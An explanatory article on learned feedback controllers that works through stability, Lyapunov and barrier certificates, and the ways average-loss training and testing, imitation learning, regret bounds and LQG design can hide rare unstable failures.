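# Worst-case guarantees for learned controllers and rare failures hidden by good average performance

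## Learned controllers, stability and worst-case guarantees

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a physical system into actions on that system. Examples include a thermostat, a car's cruise control and the software that keeps a walking robot upright. For a long time engineers chose the numbers in such rules, called parameters, by calculation or hand tuning. In a learned controller, an algorithm sets the parameters by fitting them to recorded data or simulated trials. The fit is usually judged by average performance over many trials, but a controller with an excellent average can still drive the system out of control in a few rare conditions. A worst-case guarantee is a proof that the system will behave acceptably in every case within a stated set, including cases that no trial covered.

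### The closed loop

Control engineers call the system under control the plant, whether it is a room with its heater, a car or a robot arm. The plant's state is the set of numbers needed, along with the coming actions and disturbances, to predict what it will do next. For a rough model of a room, the temperature is enough. The controller, a thermostat, measures the temperature and adds heat when the room is below the set point. The heat changes the temperature, which the thermostat then measures again. The plant and controller form a closed loop because each affects the other. A boiler on a timer runs open-loop because its heating does not depend on the temperature, so it does not make up for heat lost through an open window.

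*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, says that feedback is mainly valuable when the model of the plant is incomplete. A robot that picks up an object of unknown mass cannot compute the right force in advance, but it can correct the force from the motion its sensors register. However, even a correction in the right direction can destabilise the loop if it arrives late or is too strong. A small model is enough to show how an overly strong correction causes instability.

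Let x(t) be the room's deviation from the set point in degrees, with one reading every ten minutes. Let u(t) be the extra heating, relative to the level that would hold the room at the set point. Then

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t),

where a is the share of the deviation that would remain after ten minutes without any correction, and b is the number of degrees that one unit of extra heating adds. The simplest controller reacts in proportion to the deviation:

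u(t) = −k·x(t).

The gain k is the only parameter to learn. Substituting the second equation into the first gives x(t+1) = (a − bk)·x(t), so the loop multiplies the deviation by a − bk every ten minutes, and x(t) = (a − bk)^t·x(0). If |a − bk| is below 1, the deviation shrinks towards zero from any starting temperature, and the loop is stable. If it is above 1, any deviation grows without limit. If it is exactly 1, the deviation stays the same size, which does not count as stable here because the room never returns to its target.

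If a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, a gain of k = 1 gives a factor of 0.4, so a room that starts 2 degrees too cold is 0.8 degrees too cold at the next reading and 0.32 at the one after. With k = 3.4 the factor is −0.8, and the room overshoots every time, but by less and less. With k = 4 the factor is −1.1, and the room goes from 2 degrees too cold to 2.2 too warm to 2.42 too cold. The linear model leaves out the heater's maximum output, which would eventually stop the swings from growing in a real room. The stable gains for this room lie between −0.2 and 3.8. Other plants are unstable without control. For example, a balancing vehicle's tilt grows by itself, and if a = 1.2 and b = 1, only gains between 0.2 and 2.2 stabilize it.

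### Several state variables

Most plants have more than one state variable. Stanford University's lecture notes *Linear quadratic regulator* (2009) write the general linear plant as x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t), where x and u are now lists of numbers and A and B are matrices. With u = −K·x, the state after t steps is (A − BK)^t·x(0), and the eigenvalues of A − BK replace the single factor. An eigenvalue is a number λ for which the matrix multiplies some direction of the state by λ. Complex eigenvalues describe motion that spirals. Peet's *State-Space Theory* (2021) gives the theorem that the loop is stable if and only if every eigenvalue has an absolute value below 1. The largest of these absolute values is the spectral radius, so it is enough to check whether this one number is below 1.

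That number describes only the long run. Suppose a closed-loop matrix M has rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5). Both eigenvalues are 0.5, well within the stable range, but a state that starts at (0, 1) moves to (10, 0.5), then (10, 0.25), then (7.5, 0.125), before decaying toward zero. The test also assumes that the matrix stays fixed. *Physical AI* notes that switching between modes can make a system unstable even if each mode is stable. For example, the transpose of M, with rows (0.5, 0) and (10, 0.5), has the same eigenvalues as M, but the state of a loop that alternates between the two matrices can grow about a hundredfold every two steps.

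### Lyapunov functions

Writing out the solution as a power of a matrix works only for linear loops. A more general method uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. If such a function exists, the state has nowhere to go but the target. For the thermostat, V(x) = x² will do. One step of the loop gives

V(x(t+1)) = (a − bk)²·V(x(t)),

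which is a decrease for every x other than zero exactly when |a − bk| is below 1. With k = 1 each step leaves 16% of the previous value.

Choosing V takes some care when there are more variables. For the matrix M, the plain sum of squares fails because it jumps from 1 to 100.25 in the first step. The weighted sum x₁² + 400·x₂² works, and along the same path it falls from 400 to 200, 125 and then 62.5. Every linear loop with a spectral radius below 1 has a quadratic Lyapunov function, which can be found by solving a linear matrix equation.

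A Lyapunov function is a certificate, meaning that anyone can check it without trusting the process that produced the controller, which is a large part of its appeal for learned controllers. The doctoral thesis *Constructive Learning for Agile Underactuated Control* (Jimenez Rodriguez, 2026) is based on the observation that stability is a property of whole trajectories, while the Lyapunov conditions concern one state at a time, so a neural network can train on them state by state. But the conditions have to hold at every state in the region that the claim covers, and *Physical AI* stresses that checking them at the sampled training points does not prove this.

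### Losses, and what training does to them

A control loop is either stable or not, but training requires a number to minimise. For linear plants, the standard choice is the sum of x² + r·u² over a run, where x is the state and u is the action. This penalises both deviation and effort because the two compete. According to the Stanford University notes, a large action can drive the state to zero fast. The weight r sets how much effort counts relative to deviation.

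A case consists of a plant, a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, and each case has a loss. The average loss is the mean over a probability distribution of cases. The worst-case loss is the largest loss over a set of cases, regardless of their probability. A tail failure is a rare case whose loss is far above the average, such as one in which the control loop diverges. Because the average weights each case by its probability, it can be low even when tail failures exist.

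Much current work trains on the average quite explicitly. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) looks for one controller that does well over a whole distribution of linear plants. ("LQR" is the linear quadratic regulator, the controller that minimises the loss just described, and "domain randomization" means varying the plant at random during training.) The method draws a finite number of plants, computes the loss on each, takes the mean, and applies gradient descent. For the thermostat a step of gradient descent reads

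k_new = k − η·(dL/dk),

where L is the mean loss and η a small step size. The slope dL/dk gives the direction in which the mean rises, and the algorithm moves the gain the other way. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) gives the gradient for the many-plant problem as the average of the single-plant gradients, so with a thousand sampled plants each one carries a thousandth of the weight.

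The 2025 convergence result for these methods shows that gradient descent reaches the controller with the lowest mean loss on the sampled plants, provided that the starting controller already stabilises all of them at a sufficiently low cost and that the plants satisfy a condition limiting how much they differ. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) considers controllers that also use past measurements, because a fixed gain on the current state is limited when the plant varies. The objective is still the average, so finding its exact minimum would not by itself ensure that the controller stabilises a plant the sample missed.

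Reinforcement learning aims at the same kind of target with less knowledge of the plant. The algorithm runs the controller (called a "policy") in many trials, often with random variations in its actions, and shifts the parameters towards the variants that had a lower loss on average. According to the survey *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies* (2022), the successes of reinforcement learning made gradient-based design of feedback controllers popular. Jimenez Rodriguez cites the four-legged robot ANYmal, whose controllers were trained in massively parallel simulations with randomised physics and then used on the physical robot to cross varied terrain. He also says that a learned policy may beat a model-based controller on average and still offer no certificate for the worst case.

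### The parts of a guarantee

Suppose that the thermostat's gain is k = 1 and that nobody has measured the room precisely. All that the designer has is a range: a lies between 0.85 and 0.95, and b between 0.4 and 0.6. Then a − bk lies between 0.25 and 0.55. Suppose also that draughts and sunshine shift the temperature by at most 0.9 degrees between readings, and that the room starts within 5 degrees of the set point. The largest possible deviation at each reading is then at most 0.55 times the largest at the reading before, plus 0.9, which works out to

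|x(t)| ≤ 2 + 3·0.55^t.

The room is never more than 5 degrees off, and in the long run the bound on its deviation closes in on 2 degrees.

Like any guarantee in control, this small result specifies the plants it covers (through the ranges for a and b), the starting states, the disturbances, and the property guaranteed, here a limit on the deviation. The limit holds in every case covered, without exception. Changing any of these parts makes it a different claim.

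*Physical AI* states that no controller is robust to unspecified uncertainty of arbitrary size about the plant. In robust control, the designer specifies a bounded set of unknown dynamics and disturbances in advance. According to *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), the designer then finds one controller that is stable for everything in the set and keeps it fixed. Adaptive control instead adjusts the parameters during operation.

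It is easy to overlook which starting states a guarantee covers. *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers as a linear feedback* (2026) gives a way to build learned controllers that are stable around a target regardless of the training procedure or loss. But the guarantee covers only starting states in some region around the target, and the theorem does not give the size of that region. A robot with such a controller will recover from a small enough push, but the theorem can't be used to work out how small the push must be.

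Brunke and colleagues grade safety requirements by strength. A hard constraint must hold at all times, and a probabilistic constraint must hold with at least a stated probability. A soft constraint only adds a penalty to the loss when the system violates it, which encourages good behaviour but guarantees nothing about any single run.

A lemma in *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent* (2026) is an example of a deterministic guarantee, one with no exceptions. The controller starts with a set of candidate values for the plant's two unknown parameters and updates that set as observations come in. The lemma gives a single constant C that bounds the state at all times, for every candidate pair, every starting state up to a given size, and every sequence of disturbances up to a given size, even if an adversary picks the disturbances one by one.

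*Thompson Sampling-Based Learning and Control for Unknown Dynamic Systems* (2025) presents an algorithm that learns to control an unknown plant by experimenting on it. After a period of exploration, the mean square of the state stays bounded with probability at least 1 − P₀·exp(−t·ε), where P₀ and ε are constants and t is time. The upper bound on the chance of failure therefore falls exponentially but never reaches zero. The guarantee also provides little assurance in the early phase, when the algorithm may try unstable control laws. For that phase, the paper recommends a separate safe controller that takes over whenever the state leaves a predefined region.

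The meaning of a probabilistic guarantee also depends on what the probability is counted over. If the disturbances in the earlier thermostat example, with a − bk = 0.4, follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees, no finite bound on the temperature is certain to hold. Once the loop has settled, each reading has about a 99.8% probability of being within one degree of the set point, but that still means about one breach in 440 readings, or one every three days.

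Jimenez Rodriguez contrasts the Lyapunov certificate, which covers all trajectories from a region, with the PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound from statistical learning theory, under which the expected loss is, with high probability, below some value. A PAC bound may therefore fail to hold, and even when it holds, it limits only the average loss, so individual losses can be higher.

### Stability, safety and performance

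In control theory, safety means that the state never enters a forbidden set. A stable control loop can still be unsafe. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that reliably converges on its goal but passes through an obstacle on the way. Similarly, with the matrix M, the first state variable rises to 10 before decaying, which is a failure if it must stay below 5. Safety doesn't imply stability either, since a car that weaves forever between the lines of its lane is safe in this sense but never settles.

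The two properties need different certificates. The usual certificate for safety is a barrier function, a function h that is positive or zero on the allowed states and negative on the forbidden ones. The controller must choose actions that limit how fast h can fall as it nears zero, so that a system that starts in the allowed set stays there. Such an action may not exist, because a motor has a maximum torque and two barriers can require conflicting actions. *Physical AI* therefore does not treat the barrier condition as an unconditional guarantee.

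A stable controller can still perform poorly. A thermostat that multiplies the temperature deviation by 0.99 at each reading is stable, but it needs 69 readings, more than eleven hours, to halve the deviation. A cruise control that reacts only in proportion to the speed error will settle below the set speed on a long uphill stretch, because it produces the extra force needed to counter gravity only while some error remains. Adding a term that accumulates the error over time removes the shortfall if the loop stays stable and the engine has enough power. Designing for a very wide set of uncertainties makes the controller sluggish, and a sluggish vehicle may not be able to swerve in time to avoid a collision.

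## How a good average hides rare catastrophic failures

Suppose a manufacturer trains one controller and installs it on 10,000 slightly different plants. Each plant starts one unit away from its target. In 9,999 of them, the closed loop halves the deviation at every step. In the remaining plant, the deviation grows by 2% a step, so the loop is unstable and will eventually fail.

### Dilution and short trials

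Let the loss be the sum of the squared deviations over a trial of 50 steps. A normal plant has a loss of 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + ..., or about 1.33. The unstable plant has a loss of

(1.02^100 − 1)/(1.02² − 1) ≈ 155.

That is more than a hundred times the normal figure, but it comes from one plant in 10,000, so the mean rises by only about 1%, from 1.333 to 1.349. An engineer comparing two controllers could easily attribute a difference that small to noise. Even the bad plant's own record looks unremarkable, because its deviation has reached only 2.7 after 50 steps.

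With trials of 1,000 steps, the bad plant's loss is about 4×10^18 and the mean is about 4×10^14, which is too large to overlook. The bad plant accounts for more than half of the total loss from 159 steps onward. In much shorter trials it barely affects the mean, and a loop that grows more slowly takes more steps to show up there.

Two common choices in reinforcement learning can hide the bad plant's failure, as a short trial does. One is discounting, which multiplies the loss at step t by a factor such as 0.95^t. The bad plant's squared deviation grows by a factor of 1.0404 a step, and 0.95 × 1.0404 is below 1, so its discounted loss adds up to only 86 even if the trial never ends, which raises the mean by less than 1%. With a factor of 0.97, the sum would grow without limit. The other choice is capping each plant's loss. With a cap of 10, the bad plant adds at most 0.001 to the mean, and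 a plain success rate would be 99.99%.

All of these measures discard the ratio of two successive deviations. In the bad plant that ratio is 1.02, so a single step is enough to reveal the instability.

### Random testing

Longer trials help only if the test includes the bad plant. If the engineer draws 1,000 plants at random, the chance of missing it is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. When the sample misses it, the average loss is 1.33 however long the trials run, while the true mean over 1,000 steps is fourteen orders of magnitude higher. Training on a random sample can miss the bad plant in the same way.

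A clean test does put some limit on the failure rate. Let p be the probability that a random trial fails. The probability of no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If the true failure rate were above 3/n, n trials without a failure would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on the rate. For 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.3%, thirty times the example's true rate of one in 10,000. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million. A single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

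The rule has conditions that are easy to break. The trials must be independent and come from the same distribution of cases that the controller will meet in use. Ten trials on each of 100 plants do not count as 1,000 independent trials if the failures depend on the plant. The engineer must also fix the controller before the test, because picking the best of many controllers on the same trials makes a clean record partly a matter of luck. Each trial must also run long enough for a failure to show, since a 50-step trial of the unstable plant might well end before the failure and count as a success.

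The bound also limits only how often failures happen. If the loss in a failed trial has no limit, neither does the mean loss, even with a failure rate of at most 0.3%. Objectives that give extra weight to the worst cases counteract the dilution of rare failures in the average, but they too depend on the sample containing those cases. Even the controller that minimises the exact average loss over every plant can be close to instability.

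### Instability that the training signal does not excite

So far the failure has belonged to an unusual plant. It can also be present in every copy of the system and still be missing from the loss, if the trials never disturb the loop in the way that sets it off. Sznaier and Bozdag (2025), in *Challenges in Model Agnostic Controller Learning for Unstable Systems*, give an example with a single state variable. The plant is

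y(t+1) = a·y(t) + u(t),

with a above 1, so the plant is unstable without control. The task is to make the output y follow a reference r that jumps to some value, stays there for a while and returns to zero. The loss is the square root of the summed squared error, where the error is e(t) = r(t) − y(t).

A standard numerical search over simple linear controllers arrives at

u(t) = u(t−1) + e(t) − a·e(t−1).

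With this controller, the output copies the reference exactly one step late, so the error is zero except at the two jumps. For a jump of size 1, the loss is √2 (about 1.41). This is the lowest loss any linear controller can reach while keeping the error bounded for bounded references.

Now suppose that a = 1.1, the reference is zero, and something nudges the control action once, by 0.001. The output is 0.001 at the next step and 0.0001 at the one after, then grows by 10% a step and passes 1 at step 99. The controller does nothing during this growth, because it reacts only to the difference between the current error and 1.1 times the previous one, and that difference is zero when the error grows by exactly 10% a step. It therefore does not respond to the motion that the uncontrolled plant produces by itself. Control engineers call this an unstable pole/zero cancellation.

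The loop has lost internal stability, which requires every signal in it to stay bounded when bounded disturbances enter at any point, not only through the reference. The loss does not reflect this because the training runs start at rest and include no disturbance to the control action. Among linear controllers that keep the loop internally stable, the lowest possible loss is a·√2, or about 1.56 when a = 1.1. An algorithm that minimises the tracking error well enough will therefore end up with the unstable loop, and a better optimiser makes that outcome more likely.

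Sznaier and Bozdag prove that nonlinear controllers have the same problem. Any continuous controller with finite memory loses internal stability if it reaches the lower loss for jumps of every size and keeps the loop bounded for bounded references. They also trained a neural network with two hidden units on the same task. It reached the lower loss, but its output grew without bound once they added random noise to the control action.

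Some natural precautions do not help. Adding noise to the reference during training led to the same controller. Penalizing control effort changed the controller's parameters but left the cancellation in place. Adding noise to the control action steered the search to a stable loop, but tracking was 25% worse. The right place for the noise also depends on the plant. If the plant's output is the sum of the last two control actions, the optimal controller can let the action alternate between positive and negative values of growing size, because consecutive actions cancel in the sum. Small perturbations of the reference trigger these swings even after training with noise on the control action, and the swings do not show up in the output error.

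Another remedy is to first find any controller that stabilises the plant, then train a second one on top of it to improve tracking. The first controller leaves no unstable motion for the second to cancel. This works for plants whose inverse is stable, so the engineer must know that the plant has this property and must have a stabilising controller before training the second one.

### Imitation and compounding error

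In imitation learning, a controller learns from recordings of an expert, such as a person steering a robot arm. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, fits a function that predicts the expert's action from the state. Its loss is the average prediction error on states the expert visited. When the learned controller controls the system itself, its small errors move the state away from those in the recordings. It then bases its next action on a less familiar state, and the deviation can grow.

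Block, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, found that prediction error and performance can be only weakly linked. They trained neural networks to imitate an expert controller for a simulated two-legged walker, over runs of 1,000 steps. They made the task as easy as they could, with plentiful data, no randomness in the simulator and networks large enough to represent the expert. The prediction error fell smoothly during training, but the reward, which measures how well the walker did over the whole run, swung sharply, sometimes from one network update to the next.

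The swings persisted even when every training step used fresh expert data, so a shortage of data did not explain them. Block and colleagues traced them to the training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, which makes the parameters jitter because it computes each update from a small random batch. The jitter barely changes any single prediction, but the feedback loop amplifies it over 1,000 steps. Averaging the parameters over recent updates damped the swings with almost no extra computation. Averaging makes a good network more likely, but it doesn't guarantee how the network will behave from any particular starting state.

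Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that the amplification can be exponential in the length of the run even when the plant is stable by itself and stable under the expert. The core of their proof is a pair of plants of the form x(t+1) = A·x(t) + u(t), each with two state variables. For one choice of their free parameter, the matrices are

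- plant 1: rows (1.4, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.2), with both eigenvalues equal to 0.8;
- plant 2: rows (−0.9, 0.6) and (0, 0.2), with eigenvalues −0.9 and 0.2.

Each plant has its own expert, who sets the first variable to zero in one step and lets the second shrink to a fifth of its value. In the recordings from this part of the problem, the first variable is always zero. When it is zero, both plants move the same way and both experts act the same way, so it is impossible to tell from the recordings which plant produced them.

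The imitator copies the experts' reaction to the second variable but has no data on how to react to the first. If its reaction is k times the first variable, the loop multiplies that variable by 1.4 + k in plant 1 and by −0.9 + k in plant 2. Both loops are stable only if both factors lie between −1 and 1, an interval 2 wide. The factors are always 2.3 apart, so at least one loop is unstable. The best compromise, k = −0.25, gives factors of 1.15 and −1.15, so a deviation of 0.001 grows past 1 in size after 50 steps.

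Both plants would have stayed stable with no control action. In plant 1, the coupling between the two variables keeps the factor of 1.4 from destabilizing the plant, and the action copied from the expert removes that coupling.

If the expert were purely linear, an imitator could copy the recorded actions exactly and never produce the initial deviation. The full construction therefore adds a second region of starting states, where the expert's action follows a curve that a finite number of recordings can determine only approximately. The remaining error pushes the first variable away from zero, and the instability then makes the deviation grow.

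The theorem concerns a whole family of such problems. Some algorithm can make the average prediction error at most a constant times ε, where ε shrinks as the number of recordings grows. But for every algorithm that returns a "simple" imitator, the family contains a problem on which the extra cost in operation is at least a constant times

min(1.05^H · ε, 1/(M·L²)),

where H is the number of steps and L and M limit how steep and how curved the imitator's response may be. The factor 1.05^H is about 11 for 50 steps and about 17,000 for 200, although the second term puts a ceiling on the bound.

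The result depends on three assumptions about the learner:

- It does not know the plant's dynamics.
- It cannot try out actions or ask the expert for more data once the recordings end.
- Its imitator is simple, which means that the response is smooth, depends only on the current state, and has the same random variation, if any, in every state.

The bound holds however the learner uses the recordings, so it also covers reinforcement learning from recorded data. But it concerns the hardest problem in a family constructed to prove it, and does not estimate how often ordinary robot tasks are this hard.

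If the plant is allowed to be unstable on its own, the third assumption is not needed. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a bound with 2^H in place of 1.05^H that holds for every kind of imitator, provided the state has enough variables for the length of the run.

For stable plants, relaxing the third assumption helps. One option is action chunking, in which the imitator chooses several actions at once and carries them out without checking the state in between, while the stable plant damps errors. Another is a diffusion policy, a generative neural network that draws each action at random from a learned distribution whose shape can vary with the state. In simulations of the hard problem, ordinary behaviour cloning performed worse in operation as training continued, even though its prediction error on held-out data kept falling. Diffusion policies did better, and chunking avoided the exponential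 growth in error. Over long runs, random actions outperformed every learned policy because they did not destabilise the plant.

A more flexible, random imitator can also turn a frequent failure into a rare one that is harder to find by testing. For simple imitators, errors compound with a probability that does not shrink as more recordings are added. For a broader class of smooth random imitators, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a weaker lower bound, in which errors compound only with very low probability. The mean of a bounded cost is then small, so they prove the bound for a measure that puts more weight on the upper tail.

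Better data can also help. If the expert's recordings cover a full region of states, for example because someone added random variation to the actions, the operating error of plain behaviour cloning grows only in proportion to the length of the run. Knowing the plant's dynamics would help even more directly, because the learner could then consider only imitators that stabilise the loop. The extra operating error would then be at most a fixed multiple of the prediction error.

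### The same error through different gains

Many robot arms have a fixed low-level controller between the learned policy and the motors. The policy chooses a target position, and the controller pulls the joint towards that target like a damped spring. The stiffness sets how hard it pulls, and the damping sets how strongly it resists motion. A wrong target therefore produces a force proportional to the stiffness.

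Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, derives a limit on the probability that the arm strays further than a distance r from the expert's path within T steps. For a single joint, it is

2(T+1)·exp(−r²/(2·Γ·L)),

where L is the prediction loss on held-out data plus an allowance for the difference between that data and real operation. Γ measures how much the closed loop amplifies errors in the target. Because only the product Γ·L matters, a policy with a lower loss can have a worse limit if its gains amplify errors more.

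In the simplest model, a single mass, the long-run variance of the position error is proportional to stiffness divided by damping, so doubling the stiffness and halving the damping multiplies the variance by four. In a simulation with identical target errors throughout, that change raised the share of failed runs from 1% to 75%. The allowed distance fell from about 2.7 standard deviations to 1.3, and that far out in the tail, small changes in spread have a large effect on the failure rate. The spectral radius was 0.974 for the safer setting and 0.819 for the other. It would have ranked them in the wrong order because it measures how fast errors die out but not how strongly they enter.

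Seo then trained separate neural networks for four gain settings on a simulated task in which an arm picks up and places a can. The results are averages over three training runs per setting.

| Stiffness | Damping ratio | Prediction loss | Largest joint error | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0 | 0.679 | 2.75 | 0% |
| 200 | 2.0 | 0.382 | 3.12 | 1.3% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.714 | 3.98 | 21.3% |
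| 200 | 0.5 | 0.270 | 6.00 | 89.3% |

The setting with the lowest prediction loss failed in nine runs out of ten. Multiplying a loss measured near the robot's own path by the robot's measured response to a small push identified both the safest setting and the most fragile one.

The formula gives weaker assurance than the ranking might suggest, because it assumes that the target errors at different steps are independent and that the arm behaves linearly near the expert's path. Contact with objects breaks the linearity assumption, and drift into unfamiliar states can break the independence assumption. Seo therefore treats the product as a way to compare settings in the can task, not as a calibrated probability of failure.

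### Regret and the worst peak

Controllers that learn during operation often come with a guarantee about regret, which is the controller's total cost up to time T minus that of a benchmark that knew the plant from the start. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average cost per step approaches the benchmark's. This average is over time instead of over plants, but it can also hide rare catastrophic failures.

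Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, works this out for the plant

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t),

which starts at zero. The disturbance w is never larger than 1 in size, and a is fixed but unknown, somewhere between −Δ and Δ. The smallest peak that any controller can guarantee is 1 + Δ. To see why it can't be lower, suppose that the first disturbance moves the state to 1. Because the state was zero before, this step carries no information about a. At the next step, a may turn out to be Δ or −Δ, whichever pushes in the same direction as the control action, and another disturbance can add 1 on top. One controller attains this limit. It keeps track of the range of values of a that fit all the data so far and acts as if a were the midpoint of that range.

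In a variant of this example, the controller also receives isolated pushes at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the pushes grow without limit. The loss is 1 at every step where the state is further from zero than 1 plus a small tolerance, and 0 otherwise. The benchmark's loss is always 0. Once the first large push has revealed the value of a almost exactly, each later push keeps the state outside the limit for at most three steps. There are 19 pushes in the first million steps, so the regret is at most 57 plus a constant. It grows like log T, or like log log T if the pushes are sparser. But the worst-case peak is infinite, since the pushes have no upper limit.

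This cost treats a huge excursion and a slight one alike, so Ho repeats the argument with the size of the state as the cost. If the step number doubles from one push to the next, and each push is proportional to the square root of the time at which it occurs, the regret grows only like √T. The average cost per step still approaches the benchmark's, and the peak is still unbounded. No engineer would build this controller on purpose, but it satisfies the regret guarantee, so that guarantee alone cannot rule out an arbitrarily large excursion.

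When the cost is the size of the state, regret can also rank the controller with the best possible peak below the controller whose peak has no limit. Suppose Δ = 4, the true value of a is 1, and the only disturbance is 0.2 at the start. Because disturbances can be as large as 1, a state that stays at 0.2 is consistent with every value of a from −4 to 4. The midpoint of that range is zero, so the controller with the best possible peak never acts, and the state remains at 0.2. Its regret rises by 0.2 a step and reaches about 200,000 after a million steps, although it never lets the state exceed 5 under any permitted plant or disturbance.

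## Why the best controller on average can be close to instability

A designer can know the statistics of every disturbance, have an almost exact model of the plant and compute the controller with the lowest possible average cost, and still get an unstable loop because of the small remaining error in the model. More data and better test conditions would prevent many of the failures described so far, but not this one. Two standard problems make it easy to study because formulas exist for their optimal controllers.

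### The linear-quadratic regulator

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) minimises the weighted loss on deviation and effort, assuming that the controller can measure the whole state of a linear plant exactly. The classical results are for continuous time, where the model gives the rate of change dx/dt and a loop is stable when every eigenvalue has a negative real part.

Take the unstable plant dx/dt = x + u + w, where w is white noise, a random disturbance that is independent from one moment to the next. With u = −k·x, the loop is stable for k above 1. If the noise has intensity 1, the mean square of the state settles at 1/(2(k − 1)), so the average of q·x² + u² is

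J(k) = (q + k²)/(2(k − 1)).

The lowest value is at k = 1 + √(1 + q). Suppose the motor delivers m times the action the controller commands. The loop becomes dx/dt = (1 − mk)·x + w, which is stable when m is above 1/k. Since k is at least 2 for every q, the loop is stable for any m above one half, however large.

A loop's gain margin is the range of m that it tolerates. Its phase margin is the smallest extra lag, measured in degrees of a cycle, that makes it unstable. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, credit P. K. Wong with proving in 1975 that every LQR loop tolerates a 50% loss of gain and an unlimited increase. A year later, Safonov and Michael Athans proved that every LQR loop also has a phase margin of at least 60 degrees.

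Both margins follow from one inequality. Let L(ω) be the factor, a complex number, by which one trip around the loop changes a sine wave of frequency ω, with the sign chosen so that L = −1 marks the onset of instability. LQR guarantees that

|1 + L(ω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency,

so L never comes within a distance of 1 of the critical point. Multiplying L by m can bring it to −1 only if L was −1/m, and the inequality excludes that value for every m above one half. A pure lag rotates L without changing its size, and a point on the unit circle that is at least 1 away from −1 has at least 60 degrees to travel. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) uses the inequality to guarantee these margins at every flight condition that an aircraft's controller has to cover.

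The guarantee covers errors at the plant's input and requires continuous time. In discrete time each action lasts a whole step, so a gain that is too high causes overshoot, as it did with the thermostat. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) gives a discrete-time example in which the largest gain increase the optimal controller tolerates is less than 2√σ, even though it measures every state. Here σ is the weight on control effort, and with σ = 0.0001 the tolerated increase is under 2%.

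### Doyle's counterexample

Few controllers can measure the whole state. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem (LQG) keeps the same kind of cost but gives the controller only noisy measurements of some state variables or combinations of them. *Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control* (Zheng, Tang and Li, 2021) describes the exact solution. A Kalman filter runs a copy of the plant model and corrects it whenever the measurement differs from the prediction. The controller then applies the LQR gain to the filter's estimate as if it were the true state. Two matrix equations give the filter gain and the LQR gain.

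Safonov and Fan recall that this theory had run into trouble by 1975, which they attribute to neglect of stability margins. In one design study, an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. Another study, for the F-8C Crusader aircraft, gave disappointing results. In 1978 John Doyle concluded that LQG guarantees no stability margins. MacMillan and McCuller (2026) quote his entire abstract, "There are none," in *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*.

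Doyle's plant has two state variables, one action and one measurement y:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w,
dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w,
y = x₁ + v.

The disturbance w has intensity σ and the measurement noise v has intensity 1. The cost is the average of q·(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal controller is u = −f·(x̂₁ + x̂₂), where the hats mark the filter's estimates, and the filter adds d·(y − x̂₁) to the rate of change of both. The two gains are

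f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Suppose that the true plant responds to m·u instead of u, while the filter still assumes m = 1. The plant and filter together have four eigenvalues, which are the roots of

s⁴ + (d + f − 4)s³ + (df − 2d − 2f + 6)s² + (d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df)s + 1 + (1 − m)df.

The loop can be stable only if all the coefficients are positive. The last one gives the condition

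m < 1 + 1/(df).

With q = σ = 1, both gains are 4.24 and the limit is 1.056, so an actuator 6% stronger than the model assumes destabilises the loop. At 6%, a deviation takes about 60 time units to double, so a short trial would miss the instability.

A full stability test also gives a lower limit on m. The table shows both limits when q and σ are equal.

| q = σ | f = d | Lowest stable m | Highest stable m |
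|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 4 | 0.924 | 1.0625 |
| 1 | 4.24 | 0.921 | 1.056 |
| 100 | 12.2 | 0.938 | 1.0067 |
| 10,000 | 102 | 0.990 | 1.0001 |

A high q makes the controller suppress deviations almost regardless of the effort required, and a high σ makes the filter weight new measurements more heavily than its own predictions. Together these settings shrink the margin towards zero, even though each looks reasonable. Lowering them helps little, since the upper margin never exceeds 6.25%.

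If the same controller could measure both states, the loop would be stable for every m above 2/f, which is 0.47 for q = 1 and 0.02 for q = 10,000. The difference comes from the filter, which predicts the effect of each action using the wrong m. Its estimate therefore has an error proportional to the action, and the controller reacts to that error with a further action. The size of this extra feedback depends on df.

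### Why the average cost gives no warning

In the one-variable example, J(k) rises without limit as k falls towards 1, the edge of stability. Zheng and colleagues note that the LQR cost always behaves like this. An algorithm that starts with a stable loop and never lets the average cost rise therefore cannot leave the stable region.

With noisy partial measurements, the LQG cost does not always go to infinity as a controller approaches instability. *Benign Nonconvex Landscapes in Optimal and Robust Control, Part I* (2023) gives an example with the stable plant dx/dt = −x + u, in which the cost tends to √2/2 along one path to a point on the edge of stability and to infinity along another path to the same point. The cost can stay finite when the part of the controller that is losing stability also loses its influence on the plant.

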